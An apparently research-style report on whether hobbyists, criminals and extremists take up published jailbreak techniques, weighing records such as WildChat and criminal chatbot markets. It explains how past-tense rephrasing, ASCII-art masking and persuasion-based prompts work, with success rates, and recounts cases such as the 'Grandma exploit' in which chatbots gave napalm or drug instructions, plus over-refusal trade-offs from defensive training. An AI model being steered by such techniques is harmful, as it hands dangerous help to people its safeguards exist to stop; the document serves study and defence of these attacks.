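| A user asks for a crude joke and gets one | Toxic | Toxic | Successful jailbreak |
| A user politely talks the chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon | Not toxic | Not toxic | Normal |

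The first two conversations contain no jailbreak, and the third contains a serious one. If such sorting errors are common, the jailbreak group contains many ordinary rude conversations, while some real jailbreaks are in the normal group. The two groups would then look alike even if real jailbreaks differed a lot from normal conversations.

Piet and colleagues give some idea of how common the first kind of error might be. They used a different model to generate new answers to WildChat messages, then read the roughly 1,200 messages that drew a toxic answer. Only 54 of them, or 4.5%, were jailbreaks. Their test differed in using a new model's answers and focusing mainly on universal jailbreaks, but the result suggests that toxicity is a poor sign of jailbreaking.

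The missed jailbreaks matter more for measuring uptake. Persuasion-based prompts are usually polite, ASCII art hides the word that might trigger a toxicity score, and a past-tense request can read like a question about history. Thousands of people could have adopted these techniques without much change in the number of jailbreaks that Creo and colleagues counted.

The researchers could follow trends only in WildChat. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant, while the chatbot's toxicity fell in June 2023, which they attribute to model updates. They infer that ordinary users have reached a limit on how complex their jailbreaks get, and warn that published research could go beyond it. But even if they had identified every jailbreak correctly, steady complexity wouldn't rule out uptake, because users could adopt a technique that adds no complexity, such as putting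 a question into the past tense.

### Which records could show uptake

A record can show adoption only if it covers the months before and after a paper's publication, includes a date for each prompt, and keeps enough of the text to identify the technique. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) dates the persuasion paper to 12 January 2024 and the ASCII-art paper to 19 February 2024. The past-tense paper followed on 16 July.

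Shen and colleagues stopped collecting Discord posts on 25 December 2023, less than three weeks before the persuasion paper appeared. Their data can therefore show whether hobbyists were already using a technique, but not whether more of them used it after publication. The 198 items in *PrompTrend* all date from after the three papers were published, so it has no earlier data for comparison.

Creo and colleagues come a little closer to answering whether hobbyists adopt published techniques. Their WildChat data contains 990,372 conversations, which fits the release that Ai2, the research institute behind the log, dates from 9 April 2023 to 30 April 2024. That period includes a few months after the first two papers. They also have conversations from the DEF CON events of August 2023, before all three papers, and August 2024, after them. The two DEF CON sets differed more than any other pair,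 especially in length. But tasks and target models can change between events, and a difference in length doesn't show which techniques people used.

*WildChat-4.8M-Full*, an expanded release of the same log, covers more of the period. It contains 4,743,336 conversations, including toxic ones, and continues to the end of July 2025. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) also has suitable dates, with 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. But the threads come from cybercrime forums, and the researchers focused on how criminals adopt AI tools, so it is a poor source on hobbyists.

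| Record | Period | Persuasion (January 2024) | ASCII art (February 2024) | Past tense (July 2024) | Could it show uptake by hobbyists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Dec 2022–Dec 2023 | Before only | Before only | Before only | No, but it can show prior circulation |
| Piet and colleagues | Feb–Dec 2023 | Before only | Before only | Before only | No, and most of the choices are simulated |
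| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 2023 to mid-2024 at the latest | Before, perhaps after | Before, perhaps after | Before only | No, because it pools all dates |
| Creo and colleagues, WildChat data | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | Before and after | Before and after | Before only | Not with toxicity scores |
| Gasmi and colleagues | Jan–May 2025 | After only | After only | After only | No, because it has no baseline |
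| *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* | Nov 2022–Dec 2025 | Before and after | Before and after | Before and after | No, it covers cybercrime forums |
| *WildChat-4.8M-Full* | Apr 2023–Jul 2025 | Before and after | Before and after | Before and after | Yes, if researchers can identify the technique |

Nobody appears to have searched *WildChat-4.8M-Full* for any of the three techniques. ASCII art should be fairly easy to spot because it fills a message with symbols, though many people draw it for fun. Past-tense requests would be much harder to tell apart from homework questions. A researcher would also have to search the conversations that the toxicity software marked as non-toxic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 100,000 prompts from the version without toxic conversations to estimate how often a new language model refuses everyday requests, and notes that some of those prompts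 may still be harmful.

The log is probably big enough to show a large change in how often people use a technique. Piet and colleagues found their 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 messages, or 0.27%. If that rate held for all 4.74 million conversations, there would be about 13,000 jailbreaks. A technique used in 1% of them would appear about 130 times over nearly 28 months, or between four and five times a month.

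For the past-tense paper, this would mean about 70 uses in the 15 months before publication and, if the rate of use stayed the same, about 58 in the year or so after it. If use doubled, there would be about 116 uses after publication, and chance would be very unlikely to produce that many. If use rose by a quarter, there would be about 73, which a researcher could not confidently distinguish from ordinary variation. The 0.27% comes from 2023 and leaves out jailbreaks that failed to draw a toxic answer, so the true numbers could be quite different.

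WildChat's users are also unusual. They reach it through a website popular with programmers, and Ai2 warns that most of them work in or around IT. Because they don't have to register, they may ask for things they wouldn't ask for elsewhere. That probably makes jailbreaks more common in the log than in ordinary use, which helps a search for techniques but makes it risky to generalise from the results. The release includes scrambled versions of users' internet addresses, which a researcher could use to check whether someone who was already trying jailbreaks switched to a new technique after a paper came out, although people change addresses and sometimes share them.

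Techniques published since the summer of 2025 can be studied with *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations that people made public through share links on nine platforms. Its maintainers update it every week, and the September 2026 version includes toxic answers. Unlike WildChat, it covers only conversations that people chose to share, and hobbyists are probably more likely to share jailbreaks that worked than ones that failed.

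## Did hobbyists take up past-tense rephrasing and ASCII-art masking?

There is no clear evidence that hobbyists took up either past-tense rephrasing or ASCII-art masking. Past-tense rephrasing should be among the first published techniques they adopt, if they adopt any, because a headline is enough to explain it. Three writers learned it from the paper or its coverage and tried it, but all three were writing articles about it. ASCII-art masking takes more preparation and can fail if the model misreads the drawing. In the known reactions to it, people discuss the technique but don't report using it.

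### What the past-tense paper measured

Past-tense rephrasing turns a request for instructions into a question about how people used to do the same thing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried it on 100 harmful requests from a public test set covering ten kinds of harm. Their headline result was a rise in attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, using 20 rewordings of each request and GPT-4 as the judge. With Meta's Llama-3 70B as the judge, the rate after rewording was 65%.

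The lower figure may be closer to what a user would have experienced. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the paper's scoring method on 330 hand-labelled answers. They counted an answer as a success only if it showed a correct understanding of the harmful request and answered it completely. Their percentages imply that the method labelled 138 answers successful, of which only 55 were. The method classified 69% of the answers correctly, whereas calling every answer a failure would have been correct for 78%.

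This was a hard test because Huang and colleagues had removed the obvious refusals and included answers from 11 different attacks. They also ran the scoring method on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4 used in the original paper. We therefore can't reduce the 88% by the same proportion, but some of those successes were probably answers a hobbyist would have found useless.

The 20 attempts also matter, because repetition alone can produce harmful answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 answers to each request, without rewording it, from models that anyone can download. A strict judge scored at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, and a judge that only looked for keywords scored every request as a success.

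Single attempts therefore make a fairer comparison, and they are closer to what someone typing into a chat window would see. On GPT-4o, a direct request worked 1% of the time and a single past-tense rewording worked 57% of the time, still a very large effect for a small change.

With 20 attempts and GPT-4 as the judge, past-tense rephrasing succeeded on 27% of requests to Llama-3 8B, 53% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Future-tense rephrasing worked less well, succeeding on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and 5% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about plans.

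Past-tense rephrasing also worked better on some subjects than others. It almost always worked for hacking or fraud, but did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and sometimes struggled with very specific writing tasks, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. Explicit role-play was one of the main things people shared on prompt websites in 2023, so this unevenness probably made the technique less attractive to hobbyists. A role-play script can also set the terms for a whole conversation, while past-tense rephrasing has to be applied to each new question, so someone who already had a working script would have had little reason to switch.

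### Earlier uses of the same idea

The past-tense wording was in use before the past-tense paper. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that Microsoft's Crescendo technique sometimes ends with a question in the past tense. The Crescendo paper, which appeared in April 2024, includes an example. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's new finding was that this last step often works without the conversation leading up to it.

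A hobbyist who used past-tense wording in May or June 2024 could therefore have picked it up from Crescendo. A test for uptake would need a baseline that starts before April, and even a sharp rise after July might be partly due to both papers. Crescendo shows earlier use by researchers, but it doesn't show whether hobbyists were also using the wording by then.

Hobbyists had other ways to jailbreak GPT-4o. Soon after OpenAI introduced the model in May 2024, someone calling themselves Pliny the Prompter released "Godmode", a customised version of ChatGPT that ignored its restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*, OpenAI removed it within hours, after it had spread on X and attracted press coverage.

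Godmode makes it less likely that the past-tense paper gave hobbyists something they could not otherwise have had, but what the paper gave them may have been more durable. OpenAI could delete a chatbot that Pliny had put on its website, but to stop past-tense rephrasing from working, it had to change the model or its filters.

### Who tried it after publication

Journalists tried the technique almost at once. The Decoder's reporter repeated one of the paper's examples on GPT-4o and got the same result. A writer for the news site DailyAI did the same in ChatGPT and added that OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem. The DailyAI test shows that the technique worked in the consumer app, where extra filters might have stopped it.

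Pedamallu's article for the tutoring company FavTutor is the closest thing to a test by an ordinary user. She asked GPT-4o how to do black magic and how to rob people, and it refused. It answered the reworded versions, but on black magic she had to press it further before it described any methods. She concluded that anyone could do it, though it took her slightly more effort than that suggests. Black magic is also an odd test of safety, since explaining it reveals little dangerous information.

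All three tests count as uptake, but there is no sign that any of the writers used the technique again. Their articles are better evidence that readers had the opportunity to use it, since in July 2024 they could try it for free in a popular chatbot and expect it to work fairly often.

The page on the tips site Claude Tips only discusses the jailbreak. It explains the paper, says that the major providers have largely patched the problem, and gives readers a question to ask Claude about why refusal training fails across tenses. Someone who pastes in that question is studying the jailbreak, but a keyword search of chat logs would count them with people who are using it.

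A count of hobbyists using past-tense rephrasing could also mistakenly include similar techniques. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* describes "Time Bandit", which David Kuszmar discovered in GPT-4o. It confused the model about what year it was, so that the model would discuss modern weapons or malware as if with someone from an earlier century. Like past-tense rephrasing, it gives a dangerous request a historical setting. But it relies on confusion about the date, and Kuszmar could easily have found it without reading about past-tense rephrasing. SC Media calls him an AI researcher, so he may not count as a hobbyist either.

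A web search for Reddit threads about past-tense rephrasing found none. This is weak evidence that hobbyists did not take up the technique, because the search was a single query and did not cover Discord, prompt collections or news archives. Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, which may also have made posts from the summer of 2024 harder to find.

We also wouldn't expect many forum posts about past-tense rephrasing, since a change of tense gives people little to copy or share. Chat logs from before and after July 2024 are more promising, because a researcher could search them for users who got a refusal and then asked the same question in the past tense.

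### How long it kept working

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a developer could fix this weakness by training a model to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense. They reworded 50 of their harmful requests in the past tense, producing 394 versions. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse these and tested it on the other 50 requests. The training data also included ordinary conversations, in varying proportions, to stop the model from refusing everything.

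| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success rate | Harmless but borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the training examples, past-tense rephrasing stopped working, but the model also refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The researchers thought more data would improve this trade-off. It still gives developers a reason to be careful, because most people who ask how something dangerous was done in the past are probably just interested in history.

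Past-tense rephrasing still worked on o1-mini and o1-preview, two models OpenAI released in September 2024 that reason at length before they answer. In a later version of their paper, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported success rates of 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, with GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama as the judge, both rates were 50%. OpenAI's input filters blocked about 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The models tended to give vaguer answers, though, such as general advice on writing an article when the request was for the article itself.

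So hobbyists had at least two months to use the technique on OpenAI's newest models. It is less clear when that period ended. Eva Wolfangel, a technology journalist, told the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk in 2026 that telling a chatbot a forbidden question is for a novel hardly works any more, and that much the same is true of using the past tense. Claude Tips agrees, but neither gives test results. Wolfangel also says that every chatbot so far has been cracked by someone, and mentions researchers who succeeded with maths problems and poems.

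Past-tense requests have worked better on image models. *PAST2HARM* (2026) tested them on three generators. With the most attempts allowed, the success rate was 71% on SDXL (an older open model), 57% on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 41% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. With the fewest, the rates were 41%, 28% and 18%, respectively. Future-tense requests again did worse, at 20% to 40% with the most attempts.

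These rates are for harmful pictures, so they don't contradict Wolfangel, who was talking about chatbots. They suggest that developers who train a chatbot to recognise a trick don't always protect their other products from it. A hobbyist who gave up on past-tense questions in ChatGPT might find them useful again for making images.

### What the ASCII-art paper measured

ASCII-art masking hides the most sensitive word in a request by drawing its letters out of keyboard characters. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) first tested how well language models read such drawings. GPT-4 did best, but recognised only about 25% of the 8,424 drawings of single letters and digits. On drawings of two to four characters, its score fell to about 3%. The jailbreak can still work because the rest of the sentence often gives the model enough context to guess the missing word.

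Jiang and colleagues then tried the technique with 50 harmful requests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The average attack success rate was 52%, compared with 1% for direct requests.

| Model | ASCII-art masking, any font | ASCII-art masking, single best font |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 72% |
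| GPT-4 | 32% | 16% |
| Claude 2 | 52% | 20% |
| Gemini Pro | 76% | 60% |
| Llama 2 | 20% | 14% |
| Average | 52% | 36% |

The choice of font made a big difference on some models. On Claude 2, the success rate fell from 52% to 20% when the researchers used only one font. A hobbyist who used whatever font a free text-art website offered might have had even less success.

Many of the answers were also disappointing. GPT-4 refused only 2% of the masked requests, but gave fully harmful answers to just 32%. The other two thirds got replies that fell short of the request, perhaps because GPT-4 had guessed the wrong word. It could easily take a first-time user longer to work out which word it had guessed than to try a different jailbreak.

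Jiang and colleagues describe ASCII-art masking as efficient because it needs only one round with the target model, while some rivals need many. This measure covers computation but leaves out the effort of a person who has to choose the word, make the drawing and check whether the model understood it. The researchers released code that automates much of this, but a hobbyist would need to be comfortable running it. In that respect, ASCII-art masking is much less accessible than past-tense rephrasing, which requires only a different verb.

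### Talk about ASCII art, and later versions

Press coverage of ASCII-art masking prompted discussion, but the Lemmy comments and the blog post described earlier don't show anyone using it. Nobody has searched forums, prompt collections or press archives more widely for this technique, so hobbyists may well have used it elsewhere.

Hobbyists who ran the researchers' code would probably have reproduced its standard wording, which a search could find. A researcher could also look for masked words in the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023, to check whether masking circulated before it was published. Jiang and colleagues note that forum users often post ASCII art, so hobbyists were familiar with the medium, but this doesn't show whether any of them had used it to hide words from a chatbot.

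However, a search would have to distinguish masking from other uses of text art. *ASCII Attack* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak that leaves the whole request readable, surrounds it with decorative characters, and presents the result as art for the model to comment on. People who like decorating their prompts could invent something similar without knowing about ArtPrompt, and counting every jailbreak that contains text art would wrongly credit theirs to that paper.

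Gu and colleagues tested 11 downloadable models. One judge scored 62% of the decorated requests as successful, compared with 42% of the same requests in plain wording. The decoration did at least as well as ArtPrompt according to four of the five judges, even though the model had no hidden word to decode.

The 42% figure matters more for hobbyists. The researchers ran ten of the models on their own equipment, without the separate filters that companies put around their chatbots. A hobbyist with the same setup would get many forbidden answers just by asking, so hobbyists willing to run a model at home may have little use for either of the 2024 papers.

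Other researchers have made masking more elaborate. *ArtPerception* (2025) adds a preliminary stage that tests how well a model reads different drawings. It reports improvements over ArtPrompt of about 16% on Google's Gemma 2 and 9% on Alibaba's Qwen 2. The extra stage may be worthwhile for researchers comparing methods, but it makes the technique even less convenient for hobbyists.

*ArtPerception* also found that when Llama 3 read the drawings more accurately, it gave more harmful answers. Better reading could make newer models more vulnerable to masking, unless they also learn to refuse what they have read. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on ASCII art until it recognised about 72% of the characters, up from 10%, and the share of fully harmful answers fell only from 72% to 64%. They did not train it to refuse masked requests, though similar training worked against past-tense rephrasing.

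### Older techniques on newer models

The figures published for the two techniques in 2024 are weak evidence of what a reader of those papers could do now, because a technique can work much less often on a newer model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that strings of odd characters, of the kind Willison tried on ChatGPT in 2023, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o.

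Huang and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. They reran 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, and success rates generally fell as the models got newer. Even allowing for this, some attacks did much worse than their original papers had reported. These typically reworded or broke up the harmful request, and the model ended up answering a different question. Past-tense rephrasing carries an obvious risk of the same problem, since a model can respond with only historical information. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* also cautions that attacks several years old may have come out when models were easier to jailbreak.

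Prompts with a fixed wording now do especially badly on the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. Fixed templates, the closest equivalent to the prompts hobbyists copy from each other, succeeded in under 3% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and under 0.5% on Fable 5. The most effective attack, a program that kept revising its prompts in response to the model's answers, reached 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Hobbyists can also revise prompts by hand, but that takes more skill and patience than reusing an idea published two years ago.

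Hobbyists are still trying to jailbreak models. Deutschlandfunk reports that Pliny, now using the name Pliny the Liberator, claims to have shown that Fable 5 is unsafe and to have published the roughly 120,000 characters of instructions that Anthropic gives it. Anthropic denies this. The report does not link the claim to past-tense rephrasing or ASCII art.

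## Were persuasion-based prompts new to hobbyists when researchers published them?

Hobbyists were trying to persuade chatbots to break their rules well before Zeng, Lin and colleagues published *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* in January 2024. A persuasion-based prompt gives the model a reason to help, such as an argument, an expert's supposed approval, or a sad story. The paper added a long list of such techniques, a program to apply them, and measurements of how well they worked, but hobbyists may not have needed any of these.

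### Precedents from 2022 and 2023

In April 2023, a user of Discord's chatbot Clyde told it how much they missed their dead grandmother and asked it to play her. Clyde, which ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed in character and described how to make napalm. Kotaku's *People Are Using A 'Grandma Exploit' To Break AI* describes this exchange and a version that got ChatGPT to write out malware, both of which its reporter found on the social network Mastodon.

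Gizmodo Australia ran the same article with two embedded posts from 19 April. The writer of one couldn't get the story to work on ChatGPT at first, but succeeded after wrapping it in more fiction. The other writer responded to the "Grandma Exploit", a name evidently already in use, with a version based on the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. The OECD's incident record of the same date, *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), adds methamphetamine to the things Clyde explained, though an AI system wrote the summary.

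Researchers learned about this jailbreak from hobbyists. In *Operation Grandma*, staff at the security company CyberArk say they came across it on Mastodon while building their own jailbreaking system. Zeng and colleagues cite a Reddit post about it. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, according to a report in The Independent relayed by Deseret News.

The grandmother story is an ambiguous precedent. Zeng and colleagues classify it as an emotional appeal, but Kotaku's reporter explained it as another case of asking a chatbot to pretend to be someone else, and it is both. The *Rick and Morty* version worked without any bereavement, so the grief may have added little to the original. Nobody seems to have tested the original with and without it.

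The interviews that Inie and colleagues finished by the end of January 2023 are better evidence. The researchers sorted people's methods into five groups, one of which was "rhetoric strategies". They also observed that many successful attacks resembled manipulation and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up secrets or access. Their paper came out in November 2023, so hobbyists' use of rhetoric was already in the academic literature two months before Zeng and colleagues published.

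False authority, where the user claims to be an expert or claims that an expert approves of the request, is harder to date. No dated forum post from before 2024 has turned up that shows hobbyists using it. Shen and colleagues did find a large family of 2023 prompts that made false claims, but those claims were about the model's settings rather than the user or an expert. Hobbyists very probably tried false authority too, since it is an obvious idea, but this is an inference. The evidence for emotional appeals and for rhetoric in general is much firmer.

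### What Zeng and colleagues added

Zeng and colleagues collected 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, sociology, marketing and related fields, and grouped them into 13 broad strategies. Each technique has a name, a definition and a harmless example, such as persuading someone to quit smoking. They class nine as unethical, including threats, false promises and rumours. Most of the names were already familiar to social scientists. The researchers claim to be the first to link this research to AI safety, though they acknowledge that earlier studies had touched on social engineering.

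They then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite a plain harmful request using any technique on the list, which let them produce far more prompts than people could have written by hand. In their first experiment, they wrote 42 requests covering 14 kinds of harm and made 20 versions of each request with each technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests, but the persuasive versions got some harmful answers from it in every category.

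Logical arguments and endorsements from authorities were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time on some subjects. Threats generally did worse. The best technique also varied with the subject. Logical arguments worked better for unauthorised legal advice than for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions worked better for political campaigning. These comparisons would have been the hardest part of the paper for a hobbyist to work out alone. However, each combination of technique and subject rests on only three underlying requests, so the finer rankings could easily change with different requests.

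The paper's best-known result comes from a second experiment, in which persuasion succeeded on at least 92% of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "in 10 trials". In each trial, all 40 techniques are tried one after another until one succeeds, so ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request, and three trials allow up to 120.

| Model | Attack success rate, up to 120 prompts per request | Attack success rate, up to 400 prompts per request |
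|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |

The program stopped as soon as it succeeded, so many requests will have needed far fewer prompts than the maximum. But someone who took two minutes to write and send each prompt would need four hours to get through 120. The program had also learned from 230 prompts that succeeded in the first experiment, an advantage a newcomer with a list wouldn't have.

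As in the ASCII-art paper, only answers given the most harmful rating counted as successes. The researchers still don't settle whether the answers would do real harm, and they point out that people can find information on drug smuggling with a search engine.

Two early Claude models gave no harmful answers within three trials. A hobbyist who read the paper in January 2024 would have had good reason to try persuasion on ChatGPT but little to try it on Claude.

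### What they held back

Zeng and colleagues told Meta and OpenAI about their findings before publication. They released the list of techniques but withheld the rewriting program, and asked other researchers to apply for access to the prompts.

The researchers defend publication partly by noting that a Reddit user had already attacked a model with persuasion. They also argue that most people find persuasion difficult and would struggle to write many successful prompts even with the list, so they consider a widespread attack by ordinary users unlikely.

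The paper reveals more than this policy suggests. It prints several successful prompts almost in full, with the dangerous parts of the answers blacked out, and describes how the researchers trained the rewriting program. They also say that anyone with a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests might be able to skip the training.

Other researchers have since produced persuasive rewrites by various routes:

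- For *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a rewriting model of their own, using the published list and 520 harmful requests.
- For *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), another team used what they call "the released PAP codebase" (PAP stands for persuasive adversarial prompt) to make 1,000 prompts from 200 requests. By May 2025, then, the public material apparently included code as well as the list.
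- For *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), researchers skipped the training and used an existing "uncensored" model, one that answers requests most chatbots would refuse.

Withholding the program didn't stop other laboratories from automating the technique, but that is weak evidence about hobbyists. Withholding it may still have deterred people who would have used a finished tool but wouldn't build one. A hobbyist who already has an uncensored model would need persuasive rewrites only to get an answer from a more capable chatbot.

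### Looking for the paper's vocabulary

If hobbyists learned persuasion-based prompting from Zeng and colleagues, some might use the paper's terms in their forum posts. Nobody appears to have searched for those terms.

Such a search would need distinctive terms. "Emotional appeal" and "logical appeal" are ordinary English, and anyone who has studied psychology or sales may know "foot-in-the-door", the tactic of making a small request before a larger one. "Persuasive adversarial prompt" is far more distinctive, as is the full list of 40 techniques in its original order. A forum post that contained either would almost certainly derive from the paper, directly or indirectly.

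Researchers have adopted the terms, but the wording changes as people reuse them. *Guarding the Guardrails* credits Zeng and colleagues with the 40 techniques but describes persuasion under five headings of its own, such as "Urgency and Scarcity-Based Persuasion". A hobbyist who learned about persuasion from that paper would be using Zeng and colleagues' work secondhand, and a search for the original 13 strategies could miss that hobbyist.

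A search would also miss anyone who uses a technique without naming it, which is probably most people. Someone who tells a chatbot that they need an answer urgently doesn't usually call this scarcity. About half of *PrompTrend*'s Discord posts used psychological tactics, but the posts all date from 2025, so they can't show whether hobbyists used such tactics before researchers published them.

### Do ordinary persuasion tactics work?

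Zeng and colleagues used a trained program and many attempts, so their results don't show what a single persuasive message can do. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Call Me A Jerk*. They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to help make a regulated drug, using seven principles of persuasion that co-author Robert Cialdini, a psychologist, had popularised decades earlier.

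For each combination of seven persuasion principles and two requests, the researchers wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran each of the 28 prompts 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. The model complied 72.0% of the time with the persuasive prompts and 33.3% of the time with the control prompts.

Persuasion increased compliance with the drug request as well as with the request for an insult, which harms nobody when the user has asked for it. Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025) shows compliance rising from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug. The model often answered the drug request even without persuasion.

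The same group ran a larger study on newer models, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which can reason before they answer. They asked about six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, for a total of 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

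| Principle | What the user relies on | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already agreed to something similar | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The standing of whoever is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise and friendliness | 19% | 26% |
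| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |

Compliance varied nearly as much across the control prompts as across the persuasive ones. The control prompts for social proof got more compliance (57%) than the persuasive prompts for authority (35%), so the setting a user gives a request can matter more than the persuasion principle. The researchers warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each prompt.

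Commitment produced the largest rise, but its control seems less well matched than the others. In the researchers' example, the control is a single question, while the persuasive version starts with an exchange about a related substance. That exchange might make the model more willing to help simply by establishing chemistry as the topic. The method also closely resembles the gradual escalation that Microsoft's researchers described in their Crescendo paper, so hobbyists could have learned it under a different name.

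The rise of 16 percentage points was much smaller than the 39 points of the earlier study. Meincke and colleagues attribute this partly to the newer models and partly to the easier request in 2025, the insult. The second explanation doesn't fit their figures very well, because in 2025 persuasion raised compliance by 38 points on the drug request, almost as much as on the insult. The newer models seem harder to persuade, and their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them.

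A hobbyist can't tell from these percentages how often persuasion would work on a request of their choice. The researchers picked substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, so that they could measure a rise or fall. Persuasion may achieve very little on requests that a model nearly always refuses. All three models are also their developers' smaller, cheaper versions, and the flagship models may respond differently.

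### Would a list help someone who can already persuade people?

Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that people can get round a model's protections "with basic persuasion techniques". In the 2026 study, he and his colleagues describe these tactics as universally known and usable without special expertise. If they are right, nobody needs a paper to learn persuasion-based jailbreaking, and a rise in such prompts after January 2024 would be weak evidence that hobbyists had picked up the technique from researchers.

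Their experiments don't test the claim about expertise, because the team that wrote the prompts included several social scientists, one of whom wrote a standard book on persuasion. They also found that results depended heavily on wording, which suggests that skill does matter. Yu, Liu and colleagues offer better support for the claim, since participants with limited technical backgrounds wrote effective jailbreaks in their study.

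Zeng and colleagues introduce persuasion as something even two-year-olds do, which makes the danger from everyday users seem large. But when they justify publishing, they say persuasion is hard for most people, so the danger seems small. Both can be true if nearly everyone can persuade a little and few people do it well. But in that case, a good list of persuasion techniques might help those who have the motive but not much skill.

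Such a list could give someone who has pleaded with a chatbot and run out of ideas dozens of other approaches to try. The measurements could also steer them away from threats, which an angry user might well try first, and towards arguments and expert endorsements. But popular books on persuasion had offered much the same advice for decades, so for such a user the paper mainly added evidence of what worked on GPT-3.5.

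Nobody appears to have measured whether the list helps people jailbreak models. Zeng and colleagues' two experiments don't show this, because their program wrote all the prompts. A researcher could test it by recruiting people who have never jailbroken a model and giving half of them the list and the other half a chapter from an ordinary book on persuasion. Both groups would then attempt the same requests in the same amount of time. If they did equally well, that would strongly support the view that people don't need an academic source to write these prompts.

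Experienced hobbyists probably had less to learn. Zeng and colleagues tested techniques one at a time, in single messages, and they acknowledge that real users mix techniques and spread them over a conversation. The real jailbreaks in *WildTeaming at Scale* combined more tactics than prompts made by the paper's method.

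## Do criminals and extremists use techniques from published research?

Criminals and extremists do jailbreak chatbots, but in the best-documented cases nobody appears to have traced the method to a research paper. Where investigators could tell how someone had learned to jailbreak, the source was a forum, other members of the same group, or a trainer. But investigators usually set out to record what people did, and seldom asked where a technique came from.

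Techniques are also harder to trace among criminals, who have good reasons to hide their prompts, than among hobbyists, who like to get credit for theirs. Someone who buys a chatbot that the seller has already jailbroken never sees the technique, and could be using an academic's idea without knowing it.

### Criminal chatbots for sale

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. They found 14 services that offered a chatbot for writing malicious code, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) or scam websites. The sellers they could investigate had connected a website or program to someone else's language model, and had either added a jailbreak prompt or chosen a model that rarely refused.

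The researchers bought seven of the services and got two others as free samples. They read the source code when they had it and otherwise monitored network traffic. They then asked each service for malicious programs and checked how often the answer contained code that would compile, meaning a computer could at least turn it into a running program.

| Service | Price | How it avoided refusals | Answers with code that compiled |
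|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Jailbreak prompt on GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | Jailbreak prompt on GPT-3.5 | 5% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Older OpenAI model | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Older OpenAI model | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Older OpenAI model | 52% |
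| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Downloadable model without refusals | 21% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5, method unclear | 22% |

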